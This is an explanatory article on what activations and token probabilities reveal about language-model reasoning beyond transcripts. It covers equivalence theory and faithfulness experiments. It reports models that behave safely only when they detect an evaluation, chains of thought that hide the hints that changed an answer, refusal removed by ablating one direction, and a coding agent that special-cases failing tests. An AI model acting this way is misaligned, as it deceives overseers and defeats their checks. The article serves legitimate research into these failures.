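# What activations, token probabilities and hidden-state transitions can show about a language model that its transcripts cannot

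## What a transcript records, and what counts as a real branch

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Most leading models today write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This text often reads like a person's working notes. For example, the model might write that it compared two methods and chose the shorter one, or that it found a mistake and started again. Users read it to judge whether an answer is sound, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is pursuing something it should not.

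A transcript is the text that went into and came out of a model. When that text reports a choice, the transcript doesn't show whether the network's computation branched at that point. The report may instead follow the pattern of explanations in the training data and correspond to nothing that happened. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure quantities that the transcript leaves out and run experiments in which they change the text or the network's internal values. How a model gets from one word to the next determines what each method can show.

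### From text to the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The model turns each token into a vector, which in gpt-oss-120b is a list of 2,880 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in, so the vector at any layer is the original plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. Every layer has an attention part, which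 moves information between token positions, and a second part that works on each position separately. The vectors at a given layer and position are called activations.

At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores s into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the text so far is "6 is even, so I", and only three continuations are possible: "halve" with a score of 2, "divide" with 1 and "take" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of "halve" rises to 87%, and at 0 the system takes the token with the highest score.

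The sampler, a piece of code outside the network, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. *Tyler* (2026), a paper on reasoning without written words, writes this draw as aₜ ~ p(· | xₜ), where xₜ is the input and aₜ is the token drawn. The token is then turned into a vector and appended to the input, written xₜ₊₁ = [xₜ; emb(aₜ)], and the network runs again.

*Tyler* also states that each reasoning state has to pass through a token before it can influence later text. This is slightly too strong, because attention at the new position also reads activations from earlier positions, which carries over some unwritten results. But only layers above the one that produced a result can use it this way. Layer 20 at the new position can use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a sampled token.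 A calculation with more consecutive steps than the network has layers therefore has to go through written tokens at some point.

### What the transcript keeps

For each token that gpt-oss-120b writes, the residual stream takes on 103,680 values (2,880 after each of 36 layers) and the softmax produces 201,088 probabilities. The transcript records only the sampled token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a single hidden-state vector of 2,560 numbers at 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many. The larger figure is the storage space at 16 bits per number, so it is an upper limit on how much information the vector could hold, not an estimate of how much of it matters.

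Transcripts omit some information that bears directly on choices. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, gives two examples of what a vector may represent just before sampling: a spread over several plausible next steps, or real ambiguity about which of them is right. Both are lost when the system samples one word. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) applies this point to self-reports. An account of a decision has to include the options, but sampled text contains only the sequence that was drawn, which the model could have produced without any deliberation. A rejected option named in the text ("I considered algebra first") is not much better evidence, since the sampler drew those words in the same way as the rest.

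Someone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network, can recover the activations and token probabilities that a transcript leaves out. Both depend only on the weights and the tokens so far, so running the complete transcript through the same network reproduces them almost exactly. This doesn't work without the weights, or when the transcript lacks part of the original input, such as hidden instructions from the operator.

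### Three kinds of access

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that two networks can compute exactly the same function in different ways. What an experiment can establish about the difference depends on what the experimenter can prepare and record, and where they can intervene. For language models, it helps to separate three levels.

A researcher with text-only access can submit text and read the model's output, which is enough to run experiments. They can repeat a prompt a thousand times, change one word of it, or, if the system permits, cut off a chain of thought halfway, rewrite a sentence and let the model continue.

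Access to token probabilities shows the distribution the sampler draws from. A researcher with only the text can estimate some of these probabilities by running the model repeatedly from the same point. A thousand runs from "6 is even, so I" would estimate the 67% probability of "halve" to within about three percentage points. But a token with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a thousand runs, while direct access gives its probability in a single run.

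A researcher with access to activations can read the vectors inside the network and, in most set-ups, overwrite them and observe the effect. Looking for a choice inside the network, where it would have occurred, requires this access.

### One sentence from three programs

A toy example uses the rule from the Collatz problem, an open question in number theory. If a whole number n is even, the rule halves it, and if n is odd, the rule computes 3n+1. Three short programs apply this rule to the numbers from 1 to 100.

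Program A tests whether n is even, stores the result in a variable, and then runs one of two lines of code. Program C holds a table of a hundred finished sentences and prints the one in row n, without testing whether n is even. Given 6, both programs print "6 is even, so I halve it: 3". Their answers also match for the other 99 numbers, so a reader can't tell the programs apart from a transcript of their answers.

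Someone who can open the programs can tell Program A from Program C with one experiment. If they leave n at 6 and force Program A's parity variable to "odd", the program computes 3 × 6 + 1 and prints 19. Program C has no parity variable to force. Redirecting its lookup to row 7 makes it print the sentence about 7, with the result 22, but no setting of the lookup makes it apply the odd rule to 6. The words "so I halve it" are therefore true of Program A, but in Program C they are a post-hoc description, which is text that presents a choice or a reason that did not produce the result. Whoever filled in the table may have tested every number for parity, but that happened before the program answered. Language models learn from text in which people did carry out the steps they describe, so a model could learn to write the sentence without carrying out the steps.

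It would be easy to conclude that a real choice needs an "if" somewhere in the code. Program B shows otherwise. It evaluates a single formula for every n:

(7n + 2 − (−1)ⁿ(5n + 2)) / 4

The term (−1)ⁿ is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. For n = 6, the formula gives (44 − 32)/4 = 3. It reduces to 2n/4, or half of n, for any even n, and to (12n + 4)/4, or 3n + 1, for any odd n. Program B performs the same operations in the same order for every input, but the parity term determines which rule it applies. Changing that term to −1 while n stays at 6 gives (44 + 32)/4 = 19, as in Program A. Ordinary processors have a similar instruction called a conditional move, which is in the sequence for every input, but a stored true-or-false value determines whether it changes anything.

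### Branches inside a network

A branch is a point where the value of an internal variable selects which later computation produces the result. This definition concerns the algorithm, which *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) defines as a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs. The paper places the algorithm between two other levels of description, the task a system performs and the physical or numerical means it uses. Programs A and B use different means but both contain the parity branch, while Program C performs the same task without it.

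Most of a transformer's arithmetic looks like Program B. The same matrix multiplications run for every input, and any selection happens through the values that go into them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a partial exception because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers each contain 128 sub-networks called experts, and a small component called a router scores them all and runs only the top four for each token. There are more than ten million possible sets of four. As a result, the model uses about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights on any one token. The router selects experts whether or not the text mentions a choice, so finding that a model took a different route through its experts is poor evidence that it weighed the two options in its chain of thought.

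Other variables have to be inferred indirectly. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on a longer version of the Collatz calculation. Starting from an odd number, the calculation applies (3n+1)/2 until the result is even and then halves until the result is odd. From 7 the sequence runs 11, 17, 26 and then 13, so the first loop takes three rounds and the second takes one. The best models got 99.7% of cases right. In over 90% of the failures across all the models, the model had done the arithmetic correctly for the wrong loop lengths, usually the longest it had learned so far. A model that guessed, or copied answers from similar numbers, would not be expected to fail in this way.

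A researcher who chooses the task well can learn a good deal from outputs alone about how a computation is organised. Charton and Narayanan could draw their conclusion because they knew the mathematics of the task and could compare each wrong answer with what a particular loop length would have given. Their evidence doesn't show where in the network the loop length is represented, or in what form. For most of what language models write about, such as a choice between proofs or a change of mind about a diagnosis, nobody has an equally exact account of what the errors should look like.

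### Four conditions for a real branch

Suppose a model writes that it chose one option over another. The description matches a real branch if four conditions hold:

1. Some internal variable takes different values for the alternatives.
2. The variable has its value no later than the point where the text places the choice.
3. Changing the variable changes the later computation.
4. The variable is the one that the text describes.

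Program C has a row number, but nothing in it groups the rows into even and odd, so it fails. Showing that a large network fails is much harder. Program A's variable has a name and a place in memory, but its counterpart in a transformer may be a pattern spread over thousands of numbers at several positions. A researcher who doesn't find such a pattern may have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong tool.

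Timing matters because a model can write about a choice before anything has settled it. Suppose that in a guessing game a model writes "I have picked a number between 1 and 10" and, several questions later, writes that the number was 7. If nothing inside the network singled out 7 when the model wrote the first sentence, the model had not yet picked a number. A choice that is settled well before the text shows any weighing of options does meet this condition, and the branch may be real. However, the text gives a misleading impression of hesitation, because the outcome no longer depended on the deliberation that the reader sees.

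A program can also store a variable without using it. Suppose Program C had an extra line that computes and stores the parity of n, but still printed its answer from its table. Anyone who inspected the memory could tell even from odd with perfect accuracy and at the right moment, yet forcing the stored value to "odd" would still leave the answer at 3. Researchers face this problem whenever they use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there. To learn whether anything depends on it, they have to intervene, for instance by swapping internal values between two inputs.

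A network may also branch on one thing while its text describes another. The router in a mixture-of-experts model is an extreme case. A subtler one is a model that adds 36 and 59 by its own method and then describes the carrying method taught in school. Here the internal variables exist, are computed in time and affect the answer, but the explanation is still wrong.

### Where a described choice can come from

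When a model writes "I will use the second method", at least four things may lie behind the sentence.

The network may have computed the choice, as readers tend to assume. In that case, its activations already favour the second method before the sentence begins, and both the sentence and the work that follows depend on those activations.

The sampler may also have made the choice between two methods. If the probabilities are 52% for "second" and 48% for "first", a random draw settles which method the model names, and any reason the model then gives ("because it is shorter") played no part in the draw. Even a temperature of 0 does not remove chance altogether. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of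 them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests the server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all thousand texts came out identical. A difference between two texts is therefore not evidence that the model reconsidered anything.

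The written words themselves can also bring about a choice. Once "second" is in the text, it is part of the input to every later step. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares written intermediate results to program variables because both hold values for later use. In one of its experiments, a model worked through multiplication problems with each written step replaced by a single vector that stored the number, and it kept most of its ability. This suggests that the stored value matters more than the digits that spell it out. In ordinary chain of thought, though, the value is stored in the digits, so a researcher can change it by editing the text.

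In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in small arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes to read the value of each variable at every layer and token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was right 18% of the time before the chain of thought began, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. During the chain of thought, accuracy reached 100%. Results were similar for models from three other families. This suggests that the models work out the answer as they write, but the evidence comes from simple linear probes, which could miss a value stored in a more complicated form, and from puzzles whose solution format the researchers had fixed with three worked examples.

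Finally, the model may describe a choice it never made. In that case, some other process produced the result, and the model added a sentence about choosing because explanations usually contain one. Kudo and colleagues point out that we cannot distinguish this case from one in which the answer takes shape during the writing by observing the model's outputs, because both can produce the same text.

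A single passage can mix several of these. Suppose the sampler draws "second" when the odds were nearly even, and the model reads the word back, carries out the second method, and then adds that this method was shorter. The choice was random but governed everything that came after it, and only the stated reason is a post-hoc description.

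## Theory: when behaviour cannot reveal the computation

Two systems are observationally equivalent under an experiment if each possible result has the same probability with both. The three Collatz programs are observationally equivalent for anyone who can only enter numbers from 1 to 100 and read the answers. Entering 101 distinguishes Program C, which has no row 101 to print, from Programs A and B, which both return 304. No whole number distinguishes A from B, but both branch on parity, so the claim that the program branches on parity holds whichever of the two is running.

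So we need to know which rival explanations an experiment does not rule out, and whether they differ on the point in question. Mathematicians and philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed.

### Moore's machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published thought experiments about sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state, and the experimenter sees only an output that depends on the state.

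Suppose one machine stores a single bit and flips it whenever it receives a 1. Another counts the 1s in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0). Both display whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The counter's states 0 and 2 are different, but any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from either, so we cannot distinguish them by their outputs. Nor can we distinguish the counter from the one-bit machine this way.

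Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results in all of those experiments but behaves differently in some further one. You can build such a machine by adding a counter to the original that leaves the outputs alone until the longest experiment is over and then changes them. An experimenter who knows nothing about a machine in advance therefore can't identify it from its inputs and outputs.

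A limit on the number of states changes this. If two machines have at most n states each, and the experimenter can restart them, any difference between them shows up within 2n − 1 inputs. Two ten-state machines that agree on every sequence of up to 19 inputs will always agree. Language models run on finite hardware, so their number of states is limited too, but the limit is far too high for this kind of test to be practical. Even testing every 20-token input to gpt-oss-120b would be impossible, because its vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁶ of them.

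### A machine that converses from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that handles conversation the way Program C handles arithmetic. Programmers list every exchange that two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only a finite number of different strings in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the next input, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

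The machine has a sensible reply to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. One objection is that any computer's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, but that in the table machine a programmer thought of each clever pun in advance and wrote it down. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant games are therefore no evidence of his own skill.

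*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, defends the view that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had himself considered one such behavioural sign, that a table written last year would give no sensible answers about this year's news. He replied that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, or update the table from time to time.

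We don't need to settle what intelligence is to apply this example to a language model's account of its own reasoning. The table could contain "I tried algebra first, but a diagram is easier", and the machine would print it at a suitable moment, just as Program C prints "so I halve it".

### The same function and the same algorithm

Block also described a milder case, in which both systems reason. Martians behave just like humans, but psychologists discover that the two species draw inferences differently. One species might apply its rules directly to English sentences, while the other first translates the sentences into a logical notation, which makes the rules simpler but adds a step. Block thought it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because they reason differently. Still, a Martian who claimed to use the human procedure would be wrong.

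In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Pylyshyn treated response times as one source of evidence for strong equivalence. If a person takes longer on exactly the problems where a proposed algorithm needs more steps, that supports the algorithm, even though the answers alone are consistent with many other algorithms.

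This evidence is harder to get from a transformer, which does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. The nearest counterpart to response time is the length of the chain of thought. But a longer chain doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed more steps to reach its answer, because it can write a long explanation of something it had already worked out.

### How much an experiment can show

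He and colleagues treated the question as one of measurement, asking how many trials it would take to establish a given claim about a mechanism. Their answer depends on D*, the information distance from the true mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false.

They start with an experimenter who has a fixed set of actions available. Each action sets up the system in some way, lets it run and records certain variables. For a true mechanism θ and a rival θ′, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how strongly one trial is expected to favour the truth. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the result under θ and its probability under θ′. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The experimenter spends a share w of the trials on each action a, which gives

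D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ under θ ‖ Pₐ under θ′) ]

The minimum is taken over all mechanisms that would make the claim false, including those at the edge of that set, because the closest rival is the hardest to rule out. The maximum means that the experimenter divides the trials in the best possible way.

A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim. It must have a probability of at most α of asserting a false claim, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. He and colleagues proved that a certificate which is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

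log(1/α) / D*

trials. At an error rate of 5%, the numerator is log 20, or about 3.0. If D* is zero, the probability of asserting the claim never rises above α, even with unlimited trials.

For example, take the claim that swapping certain parts of a network changes its answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 94%, then D* = 0.94 · log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · log(0.06/0.10), which is about 0.0102 nats, and the bound is 293 trials. If the true rate is only 91%, the bound rises to about 5,230. For small gaps, halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to establish a claim.

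### Two networks with the same outputs

He and colleagues built two small networks of on-off units for which D* is exactly zero. In the recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three at every step and computes whether an odd number of them are on. The four units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1, waits two steps and reads the output, which is unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

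The chain copies the input twice to produce the output. In the recurrent network, the input spreads to units 2, 3 and 4, each of which combines it with the starting states of two other units. When unit 1 combines these three results, each of those starting states appears twice and cancels out, leaving only the input. The two networks are also equally noisy. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1, and fidelities multiply. The recurrent network's four fidelities give 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155, and the chain's two give 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155, so the output equals the input about 57.8% of the time in both networks.

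The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has zero. One theory of consciousness identifies this quantity with consciousness, but He and colleagues take no side on the theory and use the quantity as a hard test for measurement. Setting the input and reading the output at this delay cannot establish that the recurrent network's value is above zero, however many trials are run.

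Recording unit 2 after one step can distinguish the two networks. In the recurrent network, it then holds the combined parity of units 1, 3 and 4, while in the chain it holds a copy of unit 1. The two values are opposite whenever units 3 and 4 start in different states. Even with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, about 17 trials are enough to reach odds of 20:1 for the recurrent network, at about 0.18 nats of evidence a trial. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

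These odds compare only the twins. Certifying a claim about integrated information requires much more data, because an experimenter has to rule out every mechanism that would make the claim false. In another four-unit network, He and colleagues needed a median of 39,000 recorded transitions to certify a value above 1.004 bits.

They also proved that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay. But each twin works only for its own delay, and another recording or intervention breaks every equivalence they constructed.

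### When internal recordings are blind too

He and colleagues show that looking inside a network may not solve the problem. When they left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical data. Any valid 95% interval for integrated information therefore has to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials are run, and the largest value such a network can take is only 1.21 bits.

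With two hidden units, the recordings depend only on the product of the units' fidelities. Recordings of any length can't distinguish a pair with fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 from a pair with 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. An experimenter can distinguish them by setting one of the hidden units directly.

Researchers can read any activation in a language model whose weights are published. But if a study reads only one layer at one token position, it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same values there, however many prompts it uses.

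### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues also compared thirty small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, that had been trained to report whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far was odd. All of them reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer. They tested a set by replacing its units' values with values from another input, and counted it as sufficient if more than 90% of the network's answers then matched what the new values implied. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

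They found similar differences in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, the parallel components of a layer's attention part, while each of the other five needed two.

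These counts depend on the threshold. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, which barely met it. At a threshold of 95%, one of the seed models went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. Networks that need different numbers of heads may also use the same algorithm, since one may spread a variable over three units while another keeps the same variable in two. The results show that accuracy doesn't reveal where a network holds the answer, but not that one network branches where another doesn't.

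For seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues recorded their claims, and how many interventions they expected each test to need, before running the tests. Each claim had the form "at most k heads suffice". They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. This is a good result for the method, but it doesn't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because they tested only claims that a pilot study had identified as likely to hold and that were practical to test.

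The opposite claim, that no smaller set suffices, is harder to establish because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Checking all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. In six of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact number of heads needed. To recall capital cities, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while versions with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

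Formal certificates also prevented the common mistake of trying many candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and reporting the best success rate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claim in 3,600 audits of the language models.

He and colleagues also audited safety in five models by removing a single direction, a fixed pattern of values, from the residual stream. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, and now refused at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse nearly all harmless requests. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens. This measure is coarse, but the change is far too large for that to explain it. Nobody could have told from the original refusal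 rates that refusal depended so heavily on one direction.

### What carries over to language models

Exact twins are constructed cases. The six GPT-2 models get similar scores on one task, but models with different weights assign different probabilities to almost any text. A broad enough experiment on their outputs would therefore tell them apart. Researchers are most likely to be misled by behaviour when they reduce it to a single score.

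Varied inputs can rule out many mechanisms, including the simplest version of Block's table. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any model has weights. A model that correctly adds pairs drawn at random can't have stored the sums, so it must compute them. Errors narrow the options further, as they did with Charton and Narayanan's Collatz transformers.

These methods work less well on sentences in which a model describes a choice. Suppose a model writes that it picked the second method because it was shorter. A tester can make the second method longer and see whether the model still picks it. If it does, the stated reason is probably false. If the model switches, length affects the choice, but the model could have switched without comparing anything, if it had learned to associate certain kinds of problem with certain methods. Nobody has proved that D* is zero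 for these two explanations, so more inputs might separate them, but only if someone can work out where their predictions differ.

He and colleagues swapped attention heads at the last token of a prompt and looked at one-token answers, so their experiments don't fill this gap. A choice in a long chain of thought may depend on many positions and on words the model has already written.

### Safe and unsafe models under finite tests

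The same problem arises when developers test whether a model is safe. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers models that can pick up signs of being tested. He writes a model's behaviour as π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the conversation so far, h, and a further signal, z. The model counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether it is being tested. Even an unreliable signal, such as the typical layout of benchmark questions, could be enough.

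Suppose two models refuse every harmful request that looks like part of a benchmark, but only one also refuses in ordinary use. Their benchmark results have the same distribution. Santos-Grueiro calls such models normatively indistinguishable under that test. He argues that when a model is evaluation-aware and the number of tests is finite, good results show only that it belongs to the set of models that behave well under those test conditions. This holds whether the model treats tests differently from ordinary use to pursue some goal or merely fails to generalise.

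To show that such models can exist, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied the same intent. He used ordinary supervised training and no harmful content. The experiment doesn't show how often models turn out this way unintentionally.

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So if a model passes 3,000 tests, a failure rate above 0.1% is unlikely, but only on prompts drawn from the same source as the tests. The results put no limit on the failure rate for prompts that the model can distinguish from those.

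Unlike Moore's counter and one-bit machine, the safe and unsafe models behave differently in some situations. A tester who makes tests resemble ordinary use closely enough could catch the difference, and a single failure would refute a claim that the model always complies. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests find real faults, but he objects to treating a pass as proof of how the model will behave everywhere. He thinks such proof would need information beyond inputs and outputs. The blind recordings of He and colleagues show that this information must also include something that differs between the safe and unsafe candidates.

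### The case for behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, draw a different lesson from the fact that more than one process can produce the same result. They want researchers to study AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps, the way biologists and psychologists study animals and people, by observing them systematically, changing their surroundings and inferring their strategies from what they do.

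One of their examples is a pair of coding agents that both make a program pass its tests. One writes special cases for the inputs that failed, and the other finds and repairs the underlying fault. Both get the same score, but the size and structure of their edits show which agent did which. Formally, a score M fails to identify a property if two agents can have the same M but differ in the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement of the agents' actions that differs whenever the property does.

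In robotics, researchers compared learned walking controllers with simple oscillators that repeat a fixed rhythm and ignore all sensors. The two types had similar benchmark scores, but sensor noise made the learned controllers perform much worse, while the oscillators kept working. Here, changing one condition showed whether a controller used its sensors, without anyone examining its internals.

Cherep, Singh and Maes see work on a network's internals as a complement to such tests. Internal studies can support stronger claims about causes, but their results are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across many settings. Researchers can use a behavioural test to find a pattern worth explaining, then look inside the network for what produces it. The edits are enough to show that one of the coding agents wrote special cases. If that agent also wrote in its chain of thought that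 it had considered a general repair and rejected it, the edits couldn't confirm this, because they would look the same if it had never considered one.

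## Experiments on the text: hints, edits and resampling

The two coding agents' edits couldn't show whether either agent had weighed an alternative. A researcher can learn more by changing a model's input, or the text it has written so far, and testing whether its answer depends on the reason it gives. Much of the evidence that stated reasons can differ from actual causes comes from such experiments, which have also shown that written reasoning often affects the answer.

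### Hints that models leave out

The simplest design asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought for the second prompt mentions the hint.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put cues into prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the cues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought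 that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and repeats the test on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These percentages depend partly on the judge. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the texts gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0. The thousand Feynman texts showed that two such runs can differ even when the prompt is the same, so some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint.

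Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint internally and suppress it in their output. But the reasoning text is also output, so the gap is between two parts of the transcript. The experiment didn't examine the network's internal values.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any short text must leave out most of a computation spread over a whole network, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. If a model gives a chemical argument for B, that argument may have contributed to the answer even if the professor's opinion did too. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), where CoT stands for chain of thought,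 examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggest that it might. Both points are fair, but they concern how useful the text is. If a model writes that the chemistry decided its answer, but removing the professor's opinion changes that answer, its explanation is wrong.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar mismatches without planting hints. They asked models whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and, separately, whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

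Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. The reasoning in one of those runs was that India lies in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The model also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, and the reasoning in one of those was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but applying the first to the second question would have given yes.

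The full study used 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. They counted 13.49% of pairs as unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

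These contradictions are good evidence that the arguments don't come from one stable rule, but they don't show that the argument in any particular run had no effect on the answer. Swapping the names may have changed which facts the model recalled, and those facts may have led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this possibility but think post-hoc rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias in activations before the reasoning began. They describe their measure as one of behavioural faithfulness, which is necessary but not sufficient for a text to match the internal computation.

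### Cutting off and corrupting the reasoning

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions.

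In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence and the first model continued from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6% and picked 4.67%, since 6% was not among the options. Across the eight sets, the tasks ranked in nearly the same order on both tests.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To see whether the extra computing time from more tokens was enough, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy. To see whether the exact wording carried a hidden code, they paraphrased the reasoning, which worked about as well as the original. For that model and those tasks, the benefit seems to have come from the content of the sentences.

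An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues treat it as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning text written after the conclusion was settled, but they point out that such text can still be faithful. A network might compare two methods before it writes anything and then describe that comparison correctly. Cutting off the description would not change the answer, even though the comparison took place.

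### When the computation needs the text

The model answered 96% of the easier science questions correctly with or without a chain of thought. On the algebra problems, writing one raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. So its answers depended on the text mainly where the text improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, however, the text often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

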